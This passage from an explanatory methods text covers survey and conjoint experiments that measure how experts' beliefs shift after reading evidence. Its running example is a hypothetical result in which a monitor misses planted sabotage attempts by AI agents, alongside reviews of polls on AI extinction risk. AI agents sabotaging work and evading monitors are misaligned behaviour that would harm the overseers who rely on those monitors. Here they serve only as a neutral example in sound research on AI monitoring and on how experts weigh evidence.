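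Dropping people after they have read the material can undo the randomization. Hou and colleagues lost 19% of the readers of one set of articles but only 3% of the readers of another, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they read. If the control group reads nothing, it can't be tested on the material, so careless readers are dropped only from the treatment group. It is safer to check attention before assignment and then compare everyone as assigned, but this estimates the effect of being shown the material rather than the effect of understanding it. If R lowers the answers of those who understand it by 12 points, and one researcher in five skims it and doesn't react, the average difference between the groups will be 9.6 points. Forecasters have to specify which of these two effects they are predicting.

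After the reading, everyone answers the original question again, which gives the posterior belief. This includes the control group, because some people change their answers just from thinking longer about the question, or because they mistyped the first time. One researcher's change from prior to posterior therefore isn't the effect of R on her. It also helps to ask how credible people found R, since someone whose answer didn't change may have distrusted the data, or trusted it but thought it irrelevant.

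The last step is a follow-up, usually one to eight weeks later, to see how much of the change lasts.

### What the control group reads

The measured effect of R depends on what the control group reads. Suppose researchers would answer 60% on average after reading nothing and 48% after reading R. They would answer 57% after a general article about monitoring that contains no new evidence, because the article reminds them of ways monitoring can fail, and 66% after a different result that favours the method.

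| The control group reads | Its mean answer | Measured effect of R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | −12 points |
| A general article about monitoring | 57% | −9 points |
| A result that favours the method | 66% | −18 points |

All three effects are correct, and a Predictor that forecast −12 would look badly wrong in the third experiment.

The forecast in the running example is about what would happen if researchers saw R and otherwise carried on as they were, so a control group that reads nothing is a suitable comparison. But 3 of the 12 points then come from simply thinking about monitoring, which Haaland and colleagues call priming. Giving the control group a general article about monitoring removes those 3 points.

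A researcher who already expected R's findings learns little from R, so an experiment whose control group reads nothing mostly measures R's effect on people who were surprised. If the control group instead reads an opposing result, even the unsurprised researchers in the two groups will end up with different beliefs. However, separating how much of the 18 points came from R and how much from the other text requires a third group that reads nothing.

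### Learning rates

When the material contains a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards it. Suppose R reports that the monitor caught 60% of planted sabotage attempts. A researcher guessed 90% before reading it and says 78% afterwards. Her learning rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{posterior} - \text{prior}}{\text{signal} - \text{prior}} = \frac{78 - 90}{60 - 90} = 0.4.$$

A rate of 0 means that she ignored the number and a rate of 1 means that she adopted it. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, with normally distributed uncertainty, the rate depends on how unsure she was:

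$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$ is the uncertainty in her own guess, and $\sigma_{\text{signal}}$ is how far she thinks the reported figure might be from the truth. If the two are equal, she should move her guess halfway to the reported figure.

Rates for single people can be absurd. Someone who guessed 61% and then says 58% has a learning rate of 3. Economists therefore usually estimate one rate for the whole sample, with the regression

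$$\text{update}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i G_i + \beta_2 T_i + \beta_3 G_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is 1 for people who saw the number and 0 for the rest, and $G_i$ is the gap between the number and the person's prior. The control group's drift towards the number goes into $\beta_3$, and $\beta_1$ is the learning rate. If the control group closes 10% of the gap by itself and the treated group closes 50%, the learning rate is 0.4.

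Among the experiments Haaland and colleagues list, the learning rate was 0.39 for people who saw a professional inflation forecast and 0.18 for people who saw past house-price growth. For people who saw a professional forecast about recessions, the rate was 0.32 at first and 0.13 two weeks later.

A learning rate divides the change in a respondent's belief by the gap between her prior and the number she was shown, but an argument doesn't supply that number. Suppose a researcher reads an argument that the monitor learned from the same data as the agents it watches and so has the same blind spots, and her probability that the method is adequate falls from 60% to 48%. Her learning rate is 0.2 if the argument is taken to imply 0% and 0.6 if it is taken to imply 40%, and the correct value can't be determined from the data.

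Even the numerical version of R gives a learning rate only for beliefs about the catch rate. Two researchers who both end up at 78% for the catch rate can still disagree about whether that is adequate, which is what the company wants to know. For that question, it is better to forecast the plain difference between the groups.

### Guessing the purpose and copying the number

A researcher who reads two pages about a monitor's failures and then sees the adequacy question a second time can easily guess the study's purpose. This can produce a demand effect, where she lowers her answer to be helpful or, if she works on monitoring, refuses to change it.

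The general evidence on demand effects is fairly reassuring. Haaland and colleagues describe "demand treatments", in which the experimenter tells some respondents which result to expect. In the running example, one random group might hear that the experimenters expect lower answers, and another that they expect higher ones. If the two groups' answers differ by only 2 points, demand of that strength could hardly explain a 12-point effect. In survey experiments on the economy and on politics, people responded only moderately to such hints. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024), a later review, adds that respondents usually have only vague ideas about a study's purpose, but warns that the problem can be worse on sensitive subjects. Alignment researchers know a lot about experiments, and some have careers that depend on the answer, so these findings may not apply to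 them.

Both reviews recommend an obfuscated follow-up, in which the same people later receive a survey that looks unrelated. It has a vague invitation, a different consent form and several questions on other subjects before the outcome question. Respondents have no reason to connect it with the first study, and so no reason to please the experimenters. This works with people who regularly get invitations from a large survey company. It would be hard to do with a few hundred researchers who talk to each other, though the question could perhaps be added to a survey that the field already answers every year.

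Another common remedy is to pay people for accurate answers, but the adequacy question has no known answer to check theirs against. Anonymity is easier to arrange, and it may matter more in a field where a respondent's colleagues could have written R.

Anchoring can also affect the results. People who have just seen a number tend to give answers closer to it, even if it has nothing to do with the question. If R mentions a 60% catch rate, some researchers' probability of adequacy may drift towards 60%. To test for this, experimenters can show a separate group an irrelevant number and see whether their answers move. They can also ask some questions on a different scale, or in words such as "likely" and "unlikely", which leave no number to copy. Anchoring fades quickly, so an effect that lasts a few weeks probably has another cause.

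### The AI Impacts poll

A poll of the American public shows how confusing the results can be. AI Impacts, a group best known for surveying AI researchers, ran the poll to learn how people react to arguments that AI is dangerous. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four rounds with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. The write-up describes a "small and scrappy poll" with no careful analysis.

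Each person first gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Then they read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. One of the eleven was a control. The introduction presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, like the others, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

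In the main round, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. On average, the ten real arguments raised it by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. With 500 people, about 100 raised their probability and 75 lowered it. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to do either, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in fifteen.

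In the AI Impacts poll, the music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising people's probability of extinction but third from the top in how compelling they found it. AI Impacts thought that overall it looked much like the other arguments. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their probability from 26% to 0%. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is probably mostly noise. The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned that experts give extinction a probability of around 5%, performed worst. A reader of the post suggested that people had moved towards the 5%, which would be anchoring.

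People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose from buttons with ranges gave much lower initial probabilities, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. So for R, a slider would add noise to the before-and-after changes, and buttons might change the starting level.

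In a small early round, each argument had counterarguments listed below it. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the average change was upward. People were not randomly assigned to the rounds, so something else could have changed as well. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a split of 21 to 7, and the counterarguments are the most likely explanation.

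### Arguments on both sides

A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence that seeing both sides changes how much people revise their probabilities. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People gave an initial probability, questioned a language model about the problem for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. A random half first read arguments by the model for both answers.

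People in both groups moved towards the answer the model favoured. Those who had read both arguments moved by 1.07 in log-odds, and the others by 1.60. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so for someone starting at 50%, a move of 1.07 leads to about 74% and one of 1.60 to about 83%.

These questions had known answers, so Recchia and colleagues could check whether moving less was an improvement. People who had read both arguments were more often right when the model was wrong, but their caution also made them doubt its correct answers. Over all the questions, they weren't significantly more accurate, and their final probabilities were slightly worse calibrated.

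The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation with the model, so it can't show what the arguments would have done by themselves. It does suggest that a Predictor making a forecast about R should specify whether the experts see R alone or with the best objection to it. Experts surveyed about an unpublished result usually see it without objections, but colleagues start finding objections once it is public. A Predictor might correctly forecast a fall of 12 points from R alone when the fall would be only 5 points with an objection attached. The experimenter can test both forecasts by adding a third group.

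### Managers and machine-learning researchers

Most of the evidence so far comes from members of the public, who have usually thought less about the question than experts have. In another experiment, Cowgill and colleagues studied a group somewhat closer to experts, about 500 people with management experience. About half said they made, or might make, decisions about adopting AI.

Each participant judged two business cases about AI, one on hiring and one on lending. Between the cases, a third of the participants read a *Fortune* op-ed arguing that AI can't be fully rid of bias, a third read a *Harvard Business Review* op-ed arguing that algorithms can still be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. The first op-ed lowered people's view of the AI by 0.16 standard deviations, and the second raised it by 0.24. Without the group that read neither, the experiment would have found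 a gap of 0.40 but couldn't have shown how much of it came from each op-ed. The *Fortune* op-ed also made managers think lawsuits were more likely, so some of its effect on adoption may have come from fear of lawsuits rather than a changed view of bias.

The experiment also tested the effect of showing managers a fact. In both cases the AI treated men and women unequally, but the existing process treated them more unequally. A random third of the managers automatically saw the figures for the existing process, which raised their view of the AI by 0.52 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the friendlier op-ed did. A single figure may have carried unusual weight because the managers were judging invented cases on which they had no settled opinion. Still, a Predictor that forecasts reactions to results well might not forecast reactions to arguments well, so a test should include both.

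*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest case for AI experts. It surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the baseline, was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a scale from 1 to 5.

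Concern about AI rose slightly, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. Field suggests that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. The data can't really support that, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19. Even if first and second answers correlated at 0.8, the effects of two texts would have to differ by about 0.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on that statement, so a text could have closed a fifth of that gap without producing a significant result.

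A null result is more informative when the same experiment includes another treatment that does shift opinions. Hou and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and they found little or no effect. They also gave one group articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which did shift opinions, so the survey could detect at least a large change. An experiment on alignment researchers could likewise include one result that nearly everyone would expect to change minds.

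Asking experts to rate a text does not show whether it changes their beliefs, since they may like it and keep the same opinion. Field cites earlier work by Vael Gates, which found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical readings written for their own field to more philosophical ones. That finding comes from a pilot in which 28 researchers rated how much they liked several introductions to AI safety, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. The pilot did not record beliefs before and after reading, and it had no randomized control group. Field's experiment and the AI Impacts poll also collected ratings of the material. Russell's text was rated most plausible in Field's experiment, and people in the AI Impacts poll found the music argument more compelling than most of the others.

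Familiarity with a subject probably also changes how people respond to an argument about it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, presented his case and answered objections. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people, who estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

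| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher probability afterwards | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

The pattern is consistent with the idea that people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But the event had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand. The figure for experts comes from two people who moved down.

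If the pattern is real, a Predictor that learned how arguments affect the general public would overestimate their effects on experts. R would also need to be new to the people who read it. A survey should ask respondents whether they have already seen R before it shows R to them, while both groups can still answer in the same way.

### When the wording matters more than the news

Experts' answers can depend on the wording of a question as well as on what they have read. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the latest round, published in September 2026, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. When the question asked about automating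 every occupation instead, the date was 2098.

If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why people's jobs would stay impossible to automate for another 56 years. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and wording contribute. Differences between respondents are an unlikely explanation, because at least one survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gave participants random subsets of the questions, so similar people answered each version.

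A change of wording moved the experts' date for machine intelligence more than four times as far as it moved over a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date moved 12 years, from 2059 to 2047, the largest change between consecutive rounds. It moved another five years, to 2042, in the latest round, for which the 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered in December 2024.

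Not every change of wording has an effect like this. The latest survey also asked three versions of a question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three together. The choice of statistic did matter a lot. The median for the general version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can push the median from one round number to the next. A Predictor might forecast the mean almost perfectly and still be off by half on the median.

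In an experiment with R, both groups see the same wording, so a wording that raises everyone's answer by 10 points leaves the measured effect unchanged. But wording can also change the size of the effect. R might lower the probability that the method is "adequate" by 12 points, but lower the probability that the researcher would approve its use by only 4, because some researchers would approve an inadequate method if the alternative were no monitoring. The experimenter can test for this by giving a random half of each group the second wording, and can ask the Predictor for a sealed forecast of both effects.

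## Vignettes and conjoint designs that vary a hypothetical case

An experiment with R measures how much R changes researchers' answers, but not which features of R cause the change. Researchers might lower their probability because the monitor missed many sabotage attempts, because a second team found the same thing, or because they trust the people who wrote R. A company may also want to know how researchers would react to a result that doesn't exist yet, such as the same test on a more capable model. An information treatment can't measure that reaction until somebody has run the test.

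Vignettes and conjoint designs get around both problems by describing a hypothetical study and randomly varying its features. A vignette usually does this in a paragraph, and a conjoint in a table with one column for each study. The main advantage of a conjoint is that it needs fewer respondents, which matters in a field with only a few hundred researchers to ask. As Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, separate experiments on five features need about five times as many respondents as an experiment on one, while a conjoint can estimate all five effects from the same people.

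### A task about the monitoring method

One screen of such a survey might look like this:

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage attempts in the test | 500 | 50 |
| Model that the monitor watched | Small open model | Frontier model |
| Result | Monitor caught 95% | Monitor caught 60% |
| Replication | None | Independent team found the same |
| Authors | University group | Company that sells the monitor |

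For each study, researchers answer yes or no to the question "Would this study change your view of whether the monitoring method is adequate?" Each of the five rows has two possible values, and the survey software picks one at random, so there are 32 possible studies. If 100 researchers each complete ten screens of two studies, they make 2,000 judgments, and each value appears in about 1,000 of them.

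Because the software draws each row independently, the replicated and unreplicated studies differ only by chance in their other features. This is the same argument as for the coin flip, applied to the features of the studies instead of their readers.

### The average marginal component effect

Clayton and colleagues build their analysis on the marginal mean, which is the average answer to all the profiles that share one value of a feature, whatever their other features are. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the difference between two marginal means. Suppose the researchers answer "yes" this often:

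| | University authors | Company authors | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| No replication | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Marginal mean | 55% | 45% | |

The AMCE of replication is 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the AMCE of university rather than company authors is 55 − 45 = 10 points.

A Predictor might have claimed that "replication matters twice as much as affiliation". This is a claim about the ratio of the two effects, which is estimated here as exactly 2. But with 1,000 judgments for each value, both effects have a standard error of about 2.2 points, even if we treat all the judgments as independent, so the data are compatible with any ratio from about 1.3 to 3.6. If affiliation had almost no effect, the ratio could take nearly any value. It is therefore better for the Predictor to seal a forecast of each effect, and for the experimenter to check whether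 the replication effect minus twice the affiliation effect is close to zero. In this example, that difference has a standard error of about 5 points.

The AMCE also depends on which studies the experimenter includes. In the table, replication adds 10 points for university studies but 30 for company studies, perhaps because researchers don't trust a company's tests of its own product until someone else has repeated them. The 20 points are an average of the two. In general, if $b$ stands for a combination of the other features and $p(b)$ for the share of profiles with that combination, the effect of changing a feature from $a'$ to $a$ is

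$$\text{AMCE}(a, a') = \sum_b p(b)\,\big[\bar{Y}(a, b) - \bar{Y}(a', b)\big],$$

where $\bar{Y}(a, b)$ is the average answer to profiles with features $a$ and $b$.

The survey software assigned each kind of author to half the profiles. Suppose that in the real literature 80% of studies of monitors come from companies and 90% have no replication. The effect of replication is then $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 30 = 26$ points, and the effect of affiliation is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$ points. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, even though the researchers react to each profile as before. A forecast of an AMCE therefore has to specify the mix of profiles. The experimenter can reweight the answers to match a different mix, as long as the survey included every combination that matters.

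Many conjoint surveys make respondents choose one of two profiles instead of judging each separately. The mix then matters in another way, because how often respondents choose a study also depends on which study it is paired with.

### How economists and physicians judge studies

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists from leading departments to each judge four short descriptions of studies. One described a trial that gave $8,000 to low-income students. In one version, the money raised the share who completed a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the other by 1.1. The standard error was 2.9 points in both, so the results were equally precise, but only the first was statistically significant.

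Across all the descriptions, a null result made the economists think a particular journal was 14.1 percentage points less likely to publish the study (95% interval 11.9 to 16.2). It also lowered their own ratings of the study's quality by 0.37 standard deviations. Journal editors reacted about as strongly as PhD students. The sample may be unusual, though, because only 3.4% of the economists Chopra and colleagues invited completed the survey.

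Some descriptions included a forecast by other experts. If those experts had predicted a large effect, the estimated chance of publication for a study with a null result was a further 6.3 points lower than when no forecast was given. A Predictor that reasoned about how economists *should* treat surprising results could easily have got the sign wrong, since a surprising result teaches people more.

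Experts also infer details that the description leaves out, and may even make assumptions that contradict the details it gives. In a second experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated how precisely each study had estimated its main result. They rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although the standard errors were the same. So the effect of one feature can include the effect of whatever experts infer from it. For example, alignment researchers who see that a university group wrote a study may assume that it used a weaker model, perhaps even when the profile names the model.

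Psychiatrists seem to react differently to null results. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 Dutch psychiatrists each read one abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug. Those who read that the drug did no better than an existing one rated the abstract 0.81 points *more* credible on a ten-point scale than those who read that it did better. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists know how often drug trials with disappointing results go unpublished. However, the negative abstract also reported worse side effects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the null result from that of the side effects. A conjoint design would have varied the two independently. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a Predictor trained on how one profession reads evidence will predict how another profession reads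 it.

In an earlier experiment, *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American internists abstracts about three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The abstracts differed in the rigor of the trial they described (high, medium or low) and in the funder they named (a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or none).

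| Comparison | Odds ratio for willingness to prescribe |
|---|---|
| High rigor against medium | 3.07 |
| Low rigor against medium | 0.64 |
| Industry funding against none mentioned | 0.68 |
| Industry funding against NIH funding | 0.52 |

An odds ratio of 0.52 means that the odds of a physician being willing to prescribe the drug are about half as high after an industry trial as after an NIH trial. If half the physicians would prescribe it after an NIH trial, roughly a third would after an industry trial.

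The data can also test a claim such as "rigor matters twice as much as funding", but only once someone states which levels to compare. On the logarithmic scale, where effects on odds add up, the difference between industry and NIH funding is 0.65. The difference between medium and high rigor is 1.12, or 1.7 times as much. Between low and high rigor it is 1.57, or 2.4 times as much, and between low and medium it is only 0.45, which is less than the effect of funding. The claim "replication matters twice as much as affiliation" also needs specific levels, since a replication by the authors' former students is different from one by a rival company.

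Two other experiments found no clear effect of funding. Tijdink and colleagues also varied funding, and mean credibility ratings differed by only 0.12 points. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each read one of 75 abstracts from real industry-funded trials. Their confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points higher on a 0–10 scale when the abstract named the funder (95% interval −0.6 to 1.0). The sample was only large enough to detect a big effect, so a modest one remains possible.

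The physicians came from different countries and specialties, but differences in the designs could also explain the results. Each American internist read three abstracts that together covered all the types of funding, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. The internists also knew that the trials were invented and that the experiment was about funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). The French and Dutch doctors each read one abstract and didn't know which detail the experimenters were studying. Respondents can easily notice a detail that changes from one abstract to the next, and those who know the experiment's purpose may exaggerate that detail's importance, which would be a demand effect.

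A conjoint design lists every feature in a table, and respondents can see the features change, so it could overstate the effect of details that people skim past when they read a single paper. But when many features vary at once, respondents find it harder to guess which one the experimenter is testing. Chopra and colleagues varied the seniority and university of the researchers in their descriptions partly for this reason. They also repeated their analysis using only the first description each economist saw, before anyone could notice what was changing, and found a similar penalty for null results. An experimenter can run the same check on a conjoint survey of alignment researchers, though it would use far fewer judgments than the full analysis.

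### Comparisons with real decisions

People can say that a study would change their view without having to act on it, so answers about hypothetical cases may not match what people do. Referendums in Switzerland provided an unusually good test of this. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities voted on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then voted by secret ballot, so researchers know what information voters had about each applicant and how they used it.

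For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto recruited 1,979 citizens from those municipalities in 2014. Each respondent judged ten screens of invented applicants who varied in seven features, such as age, education and country of origin. The researchers randomly divided the respondents among five designs and separately gave one of the designs to students and staff at a university in Zurich. They then compared 21 estimated effects with those in the real votes.

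| Design | Average miss | Largest miss | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two profiles in a table, each judged separately | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two profiles in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One profile in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One profile in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Two profiles in a table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | – |
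| The same forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | – |

In the real votes, country of origin had the biggest effect. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired table reproduced this effect almost exactly. The paragraph describing a single applicant looked most like the real leaflets, but it showed no statistically significant effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think this is because people who saw one applicant at a time put in less effort. They spent less time on the task and more often accepted everyone, which shrinks every effect towards zero.

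The university sample did worst, even though the same design worked tolerably well with voters. This gives the Predictor a reason not to add machine-learning students to a small survey of alignment researchers just to get more respondents, since the students may weigh evidence differently.

The survey also estimated the effects of applicants' attributes much more accurately than the overall rejection rate. The paired table implied that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. So a conjoint survey might correctly measure how much a replication adds to a study's influence, yet give a badly wrong estimate of how often researchers would change their minds at all. Voting on immigrants is also quite different from judging technical evidence, and a similar archive of alignment researchers' decisions would be hard to find.

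Medical researchers have compared experts' answers to vignettes with measures of their actual practice, although they used a different kind of vignette. A doctor works through a written case, says what he or she would do at each stage, and is scored on the quality of that care. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) compared these scores with reports by trained actors who posed as patients, and with the doctors' written records, for four common conditions. John Peabody later led a larger study of 144 doctors at four medical centres, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, which again used the actors as the standard. UCSF (2004), the university where Peabody taught, presented the vignettes as an effective new way to measure the quality of doctors' care. In a comparison limited to preventive care, doctors scored 57%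 with the actors, 54% on the vignettes and 46% by their records.

These results suggest that what doctors write about a case can be fairly close to what they do with a patient. But the studies of doctors didn't randomly vary the features of the cases to test whether a given detail changed the care doctors described as much as the care they gave. The Swiss comparison did test that, so it is more relevant to forecasts of treatment effects.

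### When people contradict themselves

Conjoint tasks are hard, and people often answer the same one differently a few minutes later. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents from the American public. After five tasks, the survey repeated the first one with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, people chose the same profile only 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. None of the 9,472 respondents in their surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

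In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues asked conjoint and ordinary questions about the same political issues, then repeated both about a week later. People gave the same answer 87% to 97% of the time on the ordinary questions and 80% of the time on the conjoint.

This instability makes effects look too small. Suppose that each answer has a probability $\tau$ of being the opposite of the person's real preference. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

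$$r = (1 - \tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1 - \tau).$$

With $r = 0.77$, $\tau$ is about 0.13. These errors multiply every AMCE by $1 - 2\tau$, which equals $\sqrt{2r - 1}$, or about 0.73 here, so the experimenter divides by that factor to correct for them. If alignment researchers were as inconsistent as these respondents, the correction would raise the estimated effect of replication from 20 points to about 27, and that of affiliation from 10 to about 14.

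The ratio of the two effects would still be 2, since the correction divides both by the same number. This holds only if people are equally inconsistent whatever the profiles contain, and Clayton and colleagues found no systematic sign that inconsistency depended on the features. Inconsistent answers are therefore less of a problem for claims about the relative importance of two features than for claims about the absolute size of their effects.

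Some groups answer less consistently than others, which can distort comparisons between them. Suppose replication has a measured effect of 20 points among both academics and company staff, but academics repeat their answers 85% of the time and company staff only 73%. The corrected effects are about 24 points for academics and 29 for company staff, so a Predictor that forecast a stronger reaction among company staff was right even though the measured effects were equal. In the eight studies, the correction enlarged 82% of the differences between groups, reduced about 12% and reversed the sign of about 5%.

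The sealed forecast should state whether it refers to the answers people will give or to the preferences behind them, because the correction applies only to preferences. Inconsistency also limits how accurately individual answers can be predicted. With $\tau = 0.13$, even a Predictor that knew every researcher's real preference would match only about 87% of their answers. Experts judging studies in their own field may be more consistent than the public. Repeating one task at the end of the survey would test this and take little time.

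### Invented results, belief and deception

Experimenters have to decide what to tell experts about a study that doesn't exist. If they say it is invented, as Kesselheim and colleagues did, the experts know they have learned nothing about the world. A researcher has no reason to lower her estimate of the probability that the monitoring method is adequate because of a test nobody ran. She can only predict how she would react to a real test, and she may be wrong.

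Experimenters who let participants think that an invented study is real measure something closer to an actual change of belief, but they have to deceive the participants to do it. Tijdink and colleagues formatted their abstract to look like an entry in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and told the psychiatrists only that the survey was about how they evaluate research. They gave the invented trial some flaws because a flawless one might have looked fake.

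Alignment researchers would be harder to fool, and fooling them could do more harm. Someone who reads that a monitor missed 40% of sabotage attempts by a frontier model may well ask a colleague at the company that makes the model about it. If she believes the result, she might tell others or change her plans before the experimenters explain that they made it up. In a small field, one such deception could also make people distrust the next survey, including its true results. Randomly combining details of the case makes disbelief even more likely, since anyone who knows what such tests cost would find it odd for a small university group to have 500 test runs on an unreleased model.

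A safer method is to use a real study and vary which true facts people learn about it. If an independent team has replicated R, everyone can read R and a random half can also read about the replication. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues did something similar by mentioning or omitting the funding of real trials, although they also replaced the authors' names and didn't tell the doctors that they had altered the abstracts. This method measures the effect of *mentioning* a replication, which will be smaller if some researchers already know about it. It also can't reverse the direction of R's result, which may matter most.

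To vary the direction of a result, experimenters can ask about a test that is still running. Half of the researchers consider the case in which the monitor catches 95% of the sabotage attempts, and the other half consider the case in which it catches 60%. Everyone knows that the test isn't finished, so no one is deceived, and the Predictor can seal its forecasts for both cases. The researchers are only reporting how they expect to react, but once the test is finished, the experimenters can show the real result to a new random half of the field.

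## How well experts foresee their own changes of mind

A self-forecast is an expert's own statement of how a given piece of evidence would change her view. Self-forecasts are easy to collect from researchers before a test is finished, because one survey can ask every respondent about several possible results. Each answer predicts the change in one person's view, which no experiment can measure. If self-forecasts were reliable, a company could ask alignment researchers how results like R would affect them and would have little need for a Predictor. So a Predictor should have to beat self-forecasts as well as a forecast of no change.

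### Psychologists before and after replications

Some of the best evidence comes from psychology, where groups of laboratories have repeated well-known studies with thousands of participants. McDiarmid (2021), in *Pscyologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence* [sic], tracked what 1,096 psychologists believed before and after such replications.

Each psychologist first read summaries of three published findings in social psychology, estimated the size of each effect, and gave the probability that it was more than trivial. McDiarmid counted an effect as trivial if Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, was below 0.1.

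A random subset of the sample then read how other laboratories planned to repeat the studies. These psychologists considered six possible results, from a small effect in the opposite direction ($d = -0.15$) to a very large one ($d = 1.8$), and predicted how confident they would be after seeing each. Twelve to eighteen months later, everyone read the real results and gave their probabilities again, without a reminder of their earlier answers.

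The table gives the mean probability that an effect was more than trivial. "Down" covers cases where the replication should have lowered a psychologist's probability, and "up" covers cases where it should have raised it.

| | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| Self-forecast for the result that occurred | 31% | 70% |
| After reading the result | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian model | 5% | 97% |

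The psychologists predicted their own changes of mind very accurately when the evidence pointed down. They expected an average fall of 32 points, and their answers fell by 35. They underestimated the change when the evidence pointed up, predicting a rise of 2 points when their answers rose by 12. Ignoring noise, the skill of these average predictions relative to a forecast of no change is about 0.99 for the falls and 0.3 for the rises.

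The psychologists did not predict their reactions to the exact result, so McDiarmid estimated those predictions by drawing a straight line between the ones they made for the two nearest hypothetical results. Suppose someone predicted 20% for $d = 0.05$ and 80% for $d = 0.20$. For a real result of 0.15, the line gives a prediction of 60%, though she might have said 75% if asked. Such errors could account for part of the gap between the psychologists' predicted and actual reactions.

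The published article concluded that psychologists updated their beliefs about as much as they had predicted, and UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) describes them as good at predicting how their beliefs would change. Neither version supports McDiarmid's expectation that psychologists would be more open-minded about hypothetical results than about real ones.

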